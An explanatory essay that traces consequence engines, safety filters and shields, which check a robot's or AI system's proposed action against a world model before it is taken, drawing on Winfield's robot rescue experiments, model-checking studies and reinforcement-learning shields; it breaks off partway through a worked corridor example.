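# From consequence engines to world-model safety shields: robots and AI systems that check an action before taking it

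## Checking an action against a model before taking it

In some robots and AI systems, one part proposes an action, another predicts what would follow, and the system acts only if the predicted result is acceptable. Researchers in robotics, control engineering, formal logic and AI safety have built or proposed versions of this design under names such as consequence engine, shield, safety filter and guaranteed-safe AI.

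In *Robots with Internal Models* (2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield described a scene that shows what such a check needs. A robot is crossing a floor while a person nearby walks towards a hole deep enough to injure either of them. The robot can move ahead to the left, straight ahead or ahead to the right, or it can stay put. If it goes left or stays put, it is unharmed but the person falls in. If it goes straight ahead, both fall in. If it goes right, it may bump into the person before she reaches the edge, which is bad for both of them but much better than falling in.

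To pick the right-hand move, the robot needs to know the positions of the hole, the person and itself. It also needs the person's speed and heading, to distinguish someone walking into the hole from someone standing near it. It then has to predict where everyone will be a few seconds later under each of the four moves. Someone must also have told it which results are bad, and how bad a bump is compared with a fall. The robot has to choose before the person reaches the edge.

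Ordinary safety equipment provides very little of this. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a paper from Winfield's laboratory in Bristol and the Humboldt University in Berlin, lists the usual measures for mobile robots among people: low speed, flashing lights and alarms, and proximity sensors that stop the robot near an obstacle. A robot with only these measures would stop, and the person would fall.

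### The five parts

A task controller proposes actions to complete a task. It may be a hand-written program, a learned policy, or an AI agent, and it need not take safety into account. In the scene, it is the route-following program that would take the robot straight ahead.

The world model predicts what happens after an action. In Winfield's design, it is a simulator containing the surroundings, the robot's own body and a copy of the robot's controller, and it starts each run from the positions measured by the sensors. A world model can leave out most of the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) ask for enough detail to express the safety rules in question. For example, the model can omit the colour of the floor but must include the depth of the hole.

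The safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. In the scene, it might require that nobody enters the hole and that the robot touches nobody at more than walking pace. The specification differs from the robot's goal. A robot can always deliver a parcel a little faster, but Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, leaving nothing further to optimise.

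The verifier establishes whether an action, or a whole system, meets the specification according to the world model. Winfield's robot would do this by running the simulator once for each action and checking the result. Dalrymple and colleagues want something stronger, such as a proof or a calculated upper bound on the probability of harm. Either way, the result is reliable only if the world model is accurate. If the model omits a hole in the floor, even a valid proof that an action is safe won't prevent someone from falling in.

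The remaining part, the override, acts on the verdict. Winfield's version removes the unsafe actions from the list and lets the controller choose among the rest. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a control engineering tutorial, describes two other ways to intervene. The system can switch to a fallback when it reaches the safety boundary, or it can compute the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

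An override also needs a backup policy, which takes over after an action is refused. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for this policy. It must bring the system to a region where the system can then remain, within a fixed time and without breaking a rule on the way. Braking to a stop often meets this standard, but in the hole scene it does so only if the specification leaves out the person.

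Few authors name all five parts. Dalrymple and colleagues define their approach by the world model, the specification and the verifier, and leave open how the underlying AI system is produced. Wang and colleagues start from known equations of motion and a known set of constraints, and build their filter from a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention rule. These designs all separate proposing an action from checking it. Winfield wrote in *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014) that the consequence engine runs alongside the controller and only rules actions out. This separation lets engineers put an understandable check in front of a controller that nobody understands.

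### Terms, and two ways to be wrong

| Term | Meaning | In the scene |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything the world model tracks at one moment | The positions and speeds of robot and person, and the place of the hole |
| Action | Something the system can do next | Turn right and drive forward |
| Policy | A rule that picks an action in every state | Head for the door; stop if anything comes within 20 centimetres |
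| Horizon | How far into the future the check looks | Three seconds, which is no use if the person reaches the hole in four |
| Safe set | The states from which the system can stay out of danger indefinitely if it acts correctly | The robot is still far enough from the edge to brake |
| Missed hazard | An unsafe action that the check lets through | The simulated person stops at the edge, so the robot drives on; the real one keeps walking |
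| False refusal | A safe action that the check blocks | The robot halts for a person who was about to turn away |

The safe set is the least obvious of these. Wang and colleagues begin with a constraint set *C*, which contains every state that breaks no rule at present. A set *S* is then safe if it lies inside *C* and if, from every state in *S*, some sequence of controls keeps the system in *S* over the whole horizon. The two sets can differ a great deal. Suppose the robot is rolling at 1 metre per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and has no room to swerve. Its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, or half a metre. At 40 centimetres from the hole it has broken no rule, since it is not in the hole, but it is outside the safe set and will fall whatever it does next. (Kim and colleagues use "safe set" for *C* itself, so the phrase needs care from one paper to the next.)

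*Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this gap as the basic problem of safety-critical control. An action can look harmless now and still lead to a state from which no later action avoids disaster. Waiting can be such an action. If the person is three seconds from the edge and the robot needs two seconds to reach her path, it can safely stand still for one second. If it stands still for two, she has not yet fallen, but the robot can no longer reach her in time.

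Winfield left open the question of how far ahead the check should look. If the horizon is too short, the simulation stops before it reaches the hazard, but a horizon that is too long slows the robot down and may produce the answer too late to be useful. In some cases, control engineers can avoid this problem by finding a set of states where, at every boundary point, some available action moves the system inwards or along the boundary. Under suitable mathematical conditions on the motion, a system that starts inside such a set can stay there indefinitely, so engineers can check the points on the boundary instead of simulating forever.

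A check can err by missing a hazard or by refusing something safe. Winfield argued that neither error makes a robot less safe than the same robot without the check. A false refusal makes the robot needlessly cautious, and when the check misses a hazard, the robot does what it would have done anyway. The argument works for a robot beside a wall, where standing still hurts nobody, but not in the scene with the person. If the controller was about to move the robot right and the check wrongly blocks the move, the false refusal lets her fall.

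False refusals can come from a filter's logic as well as from bad predictions. Kim and colleagues point out that many filters test whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, not whether the proposed course would stay safe. Such a filter may block a robot that was about to steer round the hole, because an emergency stop from that spot would take it over the edge.

### One future, a set of futures, or a probability for each

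The designs differ most in the form of their predictions. Suppose the person in the same scene has stopped beside the hole, and the task controller proposes to drive past her with half a metre of clearance.

If a world model predicts only one future, in which the person stays where she is, the robot passes without touching her and the verifier accepts the action. Winfield's design works this way. It is deterministic, so the same sensor readings and settings always give the same verdict, which makes it comparatively easy to test and analyse. The 2018 version also simulates a single path for each action. That path can include how other robots react to walls and to one another, but the check doesn't cover what happens if the person steps back instead.

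Another world model might return a set of futures in which she stays where she is or takes a step in any direction. The verifier accepts the proposal only if every future in the set is acceptable. It refuses here because one of those steps puts her in front of the robot. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this treatment for human beings in particular, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection. They propose listing a class of things each person might do and requiring safety under all of them, without estimating how likely each one is. A broad list leads to many refusals, but if the list omits a step that would prove fatal, the verifier can wrongly treat the action as safe.

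A probability distribution gives each possible future a probability. For example, she might have a 97 per cent chance of staying put and a 3 per cent chance of stepping into the robot's path. The verifier compares the chance of harm with a limit, so the robot goes if the limit is 5 per cent but waits if it is 1 per cent. This is the most informative answer and the hardest to justify, because the 3 per cent estimate needs a basis and somebody has to choose the limit.

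The same choice arises when an engineer is unsure which world model is correct. If the floor may be wet, the engineer can calculate braking distance for the worst surface on a list, or give "wet" a probability and average over the possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models. They want a system to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which can be given probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which cannot.

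### Learning by trial, and trying things out inside

Many task controllers now come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, and receives a number called a reward along with a new state. It aims to find a policy that maximises the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tell the learner which action was right, because it comes to favour actions that high rewards tend to follow. But a robot that learns about holes only in this way has to fall into some, and a large penalty for falling has no effect on its behaviour until it has fallen. Designers can let the robot fall in a simulator instead, but then they depend on a world model.

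The idea of trying actions out on a model first is much older than the robots. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works this way. An engineer designing a bridge translates it into symbols, reasons with them, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, rather than building bridges at random and sending trains across to see which ones hold. Craik saw the same three steps in Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations as the tide does. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head could try out alternatives and react to dangers before they arose. He also noted that any working model differs from the thing it imitates and is therefore bound to break down somewhere.

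Half a century later, the computer scientist John H. Holland (1992) made the same point in *Complex Adaptive Systems*, which Winfield quotes. An internal model, he wrote, lets a system "look ahead to the future consequences of current actions" without committing itself to them. *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of Holland's work by Forrest and Mitchell (2016), describes his account of what makes such a model good. A model groups many states of the world into one state of the model, using categories as coarse as "moving object" and "stationary object", and adds rules for how one category leads to another. It is valid if the changes it predicts match those in the world. If a robot's model put holes and dark rugs in the same category, it would fail this test, because driving onto them has different results. Holland also developed classifier systems, in which if-then rules grew stronger when their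 predictions led to reward. Forrest and Mitchell regard these systems as a forerunner of modern reinforcement learning.

Winfield's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994) arranged creatures in a tower according to how they find out what works. Darwinian creatures do not find out; natural selection keeps the well-designed ones. Skinnerian creatures try actions and repeat the successful ones, which works only if no early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures test actions internally and discard the worst before trying any. Dennett named them after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett added that the internal test is worth having only if whatever carries it out contains a lot of information about the outside world and its regularities.

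Philosophers disagree about what counts as a Popperian creature, and their answers affect which machines qualify. Dennett sometimes included any animal that uses information from its surroundings to screen its behaviour, even fish. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks this definition is far too broad, since it would include animals capable only of simple conditioning. He requires an internal "consequence-assessor" that works out what would happen if the animal took a given action. People have one, and perhaps some mammals and birds do too. By his definition, a robot that halts when a proximity sensor fires is not Popperian, because it screens actions without predicting anything. A robot that simulates its next moves and compares the results has a better claim. Winfield had blogged about Dennett's creatures in *walterian creatures* (2007). In 2014 his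 group tried out a consequence engine on small robots, which he called artificial Popperian creatures.

The label does not settle whether such a robot is safe to be near. That depends on how each design uses predictions to judge actions, what it would do about the person at the hole, and what happens when its model is wrong in a way nobody has noticed. It also matters how much useful work a cautious check prevents, and who decides that a bump is better than a fall. A historical question is whether the later designs descend from Winfield's robots or only resemble them. The hardest question is which lessons still apply to advanced AI systems. A laboratory robot has a few dozen possible moves and a floor that can be simulated, while an advanced AI system may act by writing code or persuading people, so the answer is far from obvious.

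## The consequence engine: simulating every option and scoring the harm

Winfield's group turned the hole scene into an experiment in the first half of 2014. Christian Blum, a doctoral student visiting Bristol from Humboldt University, programmed a consequence engine for the e-puck, a miniature two-wheeled robot with short-range infrared sensors. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the design and reports how the robot behaved when one "person", and then two, headed for a hole.

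### From the tracker to the chosen action

Each cycle starts with an object tracker, which measures the positions of the robot and everything around it, and the speed and direction of anything moving. It loads these measurements into the simulator, which runs the first action on the robot's list for a fixed time and records where everything ends up and which things collided. The simulator then returns to the same starting state and runs the next action, until it has tried the whole list.

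An action evaluator converts each recording into danger scores, one for the robot and one for every other party. A separate component, the safety/ethical logic, applies a rule to those scores. After the engine has checked all the actions, it sends the result to the robot's ordinary action-selection routine, which picks the next action.

In the chapter that introduced the hole scene, Winfield began with a simpler engine that labels each action safe or unsafe and sends the controller a list of the safe ones. This is enough for a robot between a wall and a hole, where turning right or standing still will do. But in a tighter spot the list could be empty, and the controller would have nothing to choose from. He therefore proposed a scale of danger, so that the engine could always offer the least dangerous option. On this scale 0 is safe, 10 is fatal, and a low-speed collision gets a 4. These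 are the scores for the hole scene:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The rule that turns scores into a choice is short:

```
IF    all actions leave the person equally safe
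THEN  allow the actions that are safe for the robot
ELSE  allow the action(s) least dangerous to the person
```

The person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the ELSE branch applies, and the engine allows only the action with the lowest score, "ahead right". The robot's own score for that action is 4, worse than the 0 it would get by standing still, but this branch ignores the robot's scores. If the person were walking away from the hole and out of the robot's reach, all her scores would be 0. Going right would no longer hit anyone, so the THEN branch would allow every action except "ahead", and the controller would choose whichever suited its task.

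If the person is already too close to the edge for the robot to reach her, every action scores 10 for her. The rule treats her as "equally safe" under all of them, so the robot protects itself, which seems right. But suppose she is standing still to the robot's right, well clear of the hole. Going right would hit her and score 4 for her, while the other three actions score 0. The ELSE branch then allows all three, including "ahead", which would take the robot into the hole. The rule lacks a second step that compares the robot's own scores among the actions that are equally good for the person. Blum's program did not follow the rule this literally, and a later version of the engine added the missing step.

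Only the order of the scores matters in the ELSE branch, because it selects the action with the lowest score. If 4 and 10 were replaced with 1 and 1,000, the robot would still go right. The sizes of the scores matter when a program adds them together, as the working robot's program did.

Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They do not suggest that an ethicist would therefore consider the robot ethical.

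### Thirty actions every half second

The engine can test only as many actions as it can simulate before its information is out of date. Blum used Stage, an open-source simulator for robots moving on a flat floor, which ran about 600 times faster than real time on a laptop. The engine started afresh every half second, so it could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of motion per cycle. The group chose to simulate each action 10 seconds ahead, in which time the robot could travel at most a metre. The engine could therefore test 300 ÷ 10 = 30 actions per cycle.

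Each action was an instruction to drive to a particular point. Covering the whole arena would have taken too many points, so the group placed a six-by-five grid of points over a square metre around the hole and the goal. Some points were inside the hole.

The number of actions the robot can simulate is the simulator's speed-up multiplied by the refresh interval and divided by the look-ahead, so doubling the look-ahead halves the number of actions. This calculation applies only if the robot sticks to one action for the full ten seconds. If it could change its mind once, halfway through, 30 actions at each stage would produce 900 plans and need 30 times the computing power. The group avoided this by simulating only single actions and relying on the next cycle to correct a poor choice.

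A speed-up of 600 also depends on the robots being very simple. Winfield mentions a humanoid, the ECCE-Robot, whose internal simulation ran at about a quarter of real-time speed on a workstation. At that speed, simulating the next ten seconds takes about 40 seconds, which is too slow to stop the person from falling in.

### One robot, one person, two people

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A carried the consequence engine, and a second e-puck, robot H, stood in for the person. Robot H drove straight ahead and turned away from anything its infrared sensors detected at close range, but it had no information about the hole.

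A was alone in the first set of trials. The group chose A's start and goal so that the direct route ran through the hole. The engine penalised the moves that led into the hole, and A went round the edge and reached its goal every time.

In the second set, H drove towards the hole. When the simulator predicted a fall, A left its route and cut across H's path, then resumed its route once H had turned aside. A rescued H in every run. In the table a rescue means a collision, but in the arena a near miss was enough because H's collision avoidance turned it away. A person looking at a phone might not react in the same way.

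The third set added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), Winfield's account of the trials, reports that over 33 runs A rescued one of them in 16, both in 3, and neither in 14. The videos showed that A failed so often because of what Winfield called dithering. It would start towards one robot, turn almost at once towards the other, and lose so much time that both fell in.

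This happens because the engine discards its predictions every half second and starts again from fresh measurements, keeping no record of having begun a rescue. When two robots are in nearly equal danger, a small change in their positions can reverse the engine's choice from one cycle to the next. Starting again is useful when A is approaching a single robot, because each new prediction covers a shorter distance and has less room for error.

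Noise allowed A to save at least one robot in some runs. Real robots never start in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so in these runs the engine detected danger to one robot a cycle before it detected danger to the other. A set off for the first robot and turned it aside, which left one robot to save, as in the second trial. In three runs, A reached the other robot in time as well.

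The group decided not to write a rule for choosing between H and H2, partly because they wanted to see how the robot handled a balanced dilemma and partly because they thought such a rule was a matter for ethicists, not engineers. The second reason is fair, but even "finish the rescue you have started" would probably have done better than no rule. By Winfield's account, there was clearly time to rescue one robot in the runs where A rescued neither.

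A relied heavily on outside help. A motion-capture system gave it its own position and H's, and the group told it where the hole was. The engine and simulator ran on a laptop connected wirelessly to the robot. The group had written the world model by hand, so A could not have responded to a second hole. The model also assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed, which was nearly accurate because H was programmed to do so. The trials are therefore good evidence that a robot can choose sensibly in real time when its information is accurate, but they did not test whether a robot could get that information itself or predict how a real pedestrian would move.

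### A veto that also pulls

In a July 2014 post on his blog, Winfield wrote that the engine only rules out actions. That description fits the first trial, in which A had a route and the engine ruled out the parts that crossed the hole, but it fits the rescues less well.

Blum's program scored actions with potential functions. A potential function gives every point on the floor a value, and the robot heads for the best value it can reach. One function drew A towards its goal. When the simulator predicted danger to another robot, the program added a second, stronger function that favoured points close to that robot, and calculated the total at each grid point. Winfield and colleagues say that the second function was not strictly necessary but significantly improved A's reaction times. Even so, it did more than forbid actions, because it made A drive towards the other robot.

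The simple rule has a similar effect without any potential functions. If it rules out three of the four actions in the table, the robot is left with the fourth. The rule can produce a rescue only if a rescue is already among the candidate actions. In 2014 one always was, because the candidates covered the whole area around the hole. A controller that proposed only moves useful for its errand might never propose stepping in front of a pedestrian, and a rule that only vetoes actions could not add that option.

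A 2020 review, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, repeats Winfield's description of the engine and also reports that it interrupts the controller and creates new goals. It calls the resulting ethics "extremely fragile" because they depend on how the utility functions are programmed, and says that finding out whether they are right takes careful, expensive experiments. In the 2014 program, for example, whether A abandons its errand for H depends on how strong the second function is compared with the first. A sum of the two puts the person first only if someone has chosen the weights well, whereas the short IF/ELSE rule does so whatever the numbers are.

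### A corridor full of distracted pedestrians

Blum also tested the engine on a more ordinary task that involved no rescue, getting through a crowd. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, an e-puck had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five other e-pucks wandered around, which the paper compares to people absorbed in their smartphones. The engine had to keep the robot at least 22 centimetres from each of them.

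The candidate actions were again points on a grid, this time six by three. If the simulator predicted that another robot would come too close, the engine subtracted a penalty from the action's score. This penalty was typically a hundred times larger than the best possible score for progress, so it worked as a veto, but the engine could still rank the actions if all of them were bad.

To save computing time, the engine considered only goals and robots inside an "attention area" around its robot, which was smaller behind the robot than in front. It also varied how far ahead it simulated each action, from 7.5 to 15 seconds. It increased this time by 50% for the next cycle after a safe prediction, but cut it by 20% and immediately reran the simulation after a dangerous one. These measures reduced the average to about nine simulations per cycle.

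For comparison, a reactive robot drove straight for the far end and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Both versions faced the same randomly chosen starting arrangements. Blum repeated the comparison 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation, and obtained these averages:

| | Real, reactive | Real, with engine | Simulated, reactive | Simulated, with engine |
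|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Run time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

With real robots, the consequence engine cut the time in danger on a typical trip from about five seconds to about two-thirds of a second, but the robot took 61 per cent longer and travelled 37 per cent further. Danger here means only that another robot was inside the 22-centimetre limit, and the reactive robot also generally avoided collisions.

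The comparison somewhat overstates the engine's benefit. The reactive robot was not programmed to keep 22 centimetres away from anyone, and it could not have done so, because the experimenters deliberately set that limit well beyond the range of its sensors. The robot with the engine received everyone's position from a motion-capture system. Some of its advantage must therefore come from having this position data, and only the rest from predicting where the others would go. The experiment could not separate the two effects because it did not include a reactive robot with the same data.

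The prediction was more ambitious than in 2014. The simulator ran the same control code as the other robots to predict how they would react to walls and to one another. The paper reports that simulation errors grew with the look-ahead, but at this scale the predictions were accurate enough to steer by. Pedestrians have no control code to copy, but the paper argues that fairly simple models can describe people on a pavement or in a panicking crowd. It presents the experiment as a proof of concept rather than an engineering solution.

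Only one robot in the corridor had an engine. The paper warned that two robots with engines might keep stepping aside in the same direction, like people meeting on a pavement, because each would predict that the other was going straight on. Winfield and Blackmore (2021), in *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, describe a test with two such robots. Four times out of five they passed each other without trouble. Otherwise, both turned towards the same side and did a short "dance" before getting past. As in the rescue trials, small physical differences between the robots probably helped break the tie.

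### A humanoid that tests five options

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to the NAO, a humanoid robot, and cut the number of options from thirty to at most five. They wanted the robot to respond quickly, and they cite research suggesting that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time unless they stop to think.

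The arena held two small tables, A and B, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. A second NAO again played the human. The ethical robot guessed which table the human was heading for by comparing the human's gaze with the directions of the two tables, then predicted a straight path to the more likely one. It could walk to either table or to one of three points along that path. It dropped any point that the human would reach first. For each remaining option, it simulated both walks, assuming that each robot would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

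This choice of options takes much less computation than a grid, because it concentrates on places where a rescue is possible. It is also further from a pure veto, since the designers have put interception on the list in advance. The robot can therefore help only in ways that someone has thought of.

A formula then reduced each predicted outcome to one score. It gave the human a safety value based on the human's final distance from the dangerous table: 0.5 at 25 centimetres, 0.75 at about 36 centimetres and over 0.9 at half a metre. If that value was 0.75 or less, it alone determined the score. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot was following an order. The penalty for disobedience was larger than anything the robot could gain by keeping itself safe. The formula was meant to reproduce the ranking in Asimov's laws, where human safety comes before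 obedience and obedience before self-preservation.

Four experiments tested the ranking. With no order and nobody at risk, the robot turned away from the dangerous table it had been heading for. When the human told it to go there, it went. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot stopped the human, although this took the robot closer to the danger than the human came. In the last experiment, the robot had an order to go to the safe table while the human approached the dangerous one. It blocked the human first and then carried out the order. The robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second and the human at only 3, so it had plenty of time to block the human.

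The robot imposed its best option only if that option beat the next best by at least 0.2. This margin kept it from flipping between options with nearly equal scores, which had made the e-puck dither. Vanderelst and Winfield did not test the margin with two people in danger. The scores for two equally urgent rescues might never differ by 0.2, in which case the robot would carry on with what it was doing.

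### Proving that the engine keeps to its priorities

Experiments with a few dozen runs cannot establish that an engine always chooses the best available option. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) investigated this with model checking, in which a program explores every possible run of a system and tests whether a logical statement holds in all of them.

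They first rewrote the engine so that, instead of using a weighted sum, the designer states whose outcomes come first, in this case the human's, and how severe each outcome is. The new engine keeps only the actions that are best for the human, then keeps only those that are best for the robot. This adds the step the original rule lacked. When the person is standing safely to one side, the engine first discards "ahead right" and then "ahead", which would put the robot in the hole.

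The engine still adds up severities across people of the same kind to reduce the total harm. With the 2014 scores, it would choose an action that bumps into two people (8) over one that lets a single person fall (10), but it would not choose one that bumps into three (12). It no longer weighs harm to a person against the robot's errand, because the controller considers distance to the goal only after the engine has finished filtering.

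Model checking of this kind needs a finite number of situations, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. The checker, AJPF, confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because in some situations the hole lay between the robot and a human. It did confirm the weaker claim that if the robot believed a human was in danger and had a safe path to that human, the human did not fall in.

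A second tool, PRISM, calculated probabilities for the same grid. One human never fell, but the other fell with probability 0.719, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, with the hole in the way. In this crude grid a robot can cross the whole floor in one step, so the figure is not comparable with the 58 per cent from the physical trials. It still shows that a property of the controller, here its preference for the free square nearest the goal, can determine who gets rescued before the ethical rule has any effect.

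Dennis and colleagues got the more general result by testing the engine without an environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That makes 16 possible results per action and 65,536 combinations across the four actions. In every combination, the engine selected an action that it predicted would put the human in the hole only if all the other actions would have done so too. Similar statements held for the other outcomes.

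This proof shows that the engine selects actions according to its priorities for any set of predictions, but not that the predictions are correct. The checker examined a new Java version, which AJPF required, and not the Python program that had driven the e-pucks. The paper lists other limits. The priorities come from outside, and the engine cannot reason about whether they are good. It also applies them rigidly, so a robot must let itself be destroyed rather than move slightly too close to a person. Because the engine judges one action at a time, it cannot rule out a harmless-looking move that takes the robot out of the safe set.

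*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) takes up that last limit. It groups the consequence engine with the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots, and argues that both judge individual actions or short plans. It proposes tracking behaviour over a whole trajectory and keeping a running total of how far the system has strayed from what is acceptable. This could catch small deviations that add up to a problem no single check would detect. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) discusses the 2015 study in its survey of ethical machines that come with a formal evaluation.

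In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues from the Bristol and Liverpool groups addressed two of the earlier weaknesses. They wrote the decision rules in a form that both the robot and the model checker could use, so the program they verified was the one that ran. They also let the ethical layer do more than veto actions. They argued that in most settings a robot cannot list every possible action the way the 2014 version did, and that a layer that judges only the controller's proposals will miss some rescues.

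Their robot therefore has a planner for cases where all the controller's proposals would leave the human too close to danger. The planner picks the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, plus two points further along, and the simulator tests all three. If several would work and the human is far from danger, the robot chooses the point where it would wait longest, in case its predictions are slightly off. If the human is close to danger, it chooses the point with the shortest walk, because it may fall over while walking. A recorder, which they call an ethical black box, stores what the robot sensed, considered and chose, so that investigators can later reconstruct its decisions.

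Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the planner still depends on a hand-designed procedure for interceptions. Their verification, like the earlier one, shows only that the robot acts for the right reasons given its beliefs.

### Rescuing people without help from the ceiling

Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, replaced the external tracking system with a camera and laser scanner carried by a wheeled robot. They cite Winfield's engine as an earlier design similar to their own. In their scenario, a person crosses a room towards a couch without seeing a ball on the floor.

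The robot treats each object in the person's field of view as a possible destination. For each one, it plans a route using only what the person can see, then simulates the walk with everything in the room. If the route avoids the visible furniture but the simulated person trips over the unseen ball, the simulator records a collision. Because the robot cannot tell how far down the person is looking, it tries a range of gaze angles.

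When the robot finds a danger, it simulates the person's walk again with itself in different positions, looking for one that prevents the collision. This is usually near the ball. The person sees a large robot and walks round it, which also keeps them clear of the ball. As with the e-pucks, the rescue relies on whoever is in danger avoiding an obstacle, but here that may be a human.

Zapata and colleagues ran the scene 180 times in simulation and discarded 13 runs in which the robot detected no intention. In the remaining 167, the robot missed no dangerous situation. It raised a false alarm in about 20 per cent of these runs, and about two in five of its alarms were false. The main causes of the false alarms were inaccurate shapes in the internal simulator and noise in the distance measurements. When the robot detected a collision, it found a response in 85 per cent of cases, taking about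 three-quarters of a second on average.

The perfect record on missed hazards should be read with caution. A robot that detects no intention gives no warning, so some of the discarded runs may have been missed hazards. The simulated person also always walked straight to the couch at half a metre per second, and the experimenters assumed that people would take the risky path.

The trials with people were small but encouraging. Six volunteers steered the simulated person with a joystick, from a viewpoint that hid the ball, and all of them avoided the ball once the robot came into view. Five others crossed a real room while reading a sheet of paper. A backpack was in their way, and the experimenters had told them to ignore it. The robot got there in time in all five trials. The volunteers were surprised to varying degrees, but all continued to the chair.

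Thirty options already filled the 2014 engine's budget, and the newer design has more to search because it must consider combinations of people, objects, gaze angles and its own moves. The number of combinations grows quickly as the room fills up. Zapata and colleagues suggest stopping at the first move that removes the danger, ignoring moves that would come too late, and learning which destinations a particular person usually chooses. They also expect the problem of H and H2 to return. If two people are at risk and the robot can help only one, they write, it will need a system of values to choose between them, which their robot lacks.

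## Shields: working out the forbidden actions from a model and a rule

Unlike a consequence engine, a shield does most of its computation before the robot sets off. A program takes a finite model of the surroundings and a written rule, and finds every situation from which the robot can still keep the rule whatever happens next. It then forbids any action that might lead outside those situations. Once the robot is running, it only has to look up which actions are forbidden.

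Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) built such shields for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, to block unsafe actions during and after training.

### Writing the rule

Alshiekh and colleagues write their rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how events unfold. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step from now on" and **X** means "at the next step". One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres, where a learner opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save energy. These are two of the tank's rules:

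```
G (level < 100)
G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
```

The first formula requires the water to stay below 100 litres. The second requires that if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that, which limits wear. The second rule concerns a sequence of events, so a single snapshot of the tank isn't enough to check it.

These shields enforce only safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety rule, because the robot could still deliver the parcel no matter how long it has taken.

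A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that follows events and enters an error state as soon as something breaks the rule. The engineer supplies a second automaton, the abstraction, which lists what the environment can do. For the tank, up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The abstraction leaves out the heater's energy use, which the learner has to discover. The two automata together have 602 states.

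The resulting shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. Opening it at 94 could therefore bring the level to 100, and an alarm at 99 litres would come too late to prevent that.

### A game against the environment

The program finds such limits by treating the combined model as a game. The system picks actions, the environment picks any response the abstraction permits, and the system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program always assumes the worst response, however unlikely.

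A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose a corridor is five squares long, with a dead end at square 1 and an alcove beside square 3. A cart stands in the corridor to the robot's right. Each turn, the robot stays put or moves one square, and then the cart stays put or rolls one square towards the dead end. The cart never enters the alcove. The rule, G ¬collision, is that the robot and the cart never occupy the same square.

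The program first marks the positions where every move by the robot lets the cart hit it immediately. It then marks the positions where every move lets the cart either hit the robot or reach a position already marked. It repeats this second step until a round adds no new positions. The table shows the round in which the program marks each lost position, and the moves the shield allows in the others.

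| | Cart in 2 | Cart in 3 | Cart in 4 | Cart in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in 1 | Lost, round 1 | Lost, round 2 | Lost, round 3 | Lost, round 4 |
| Robot in 2 | Collision | Lost, round 2 | Lost, round 3 | Right only |
| Robot in 3 | Anything but left | Collision | Alcove only | Stay, or alcove |

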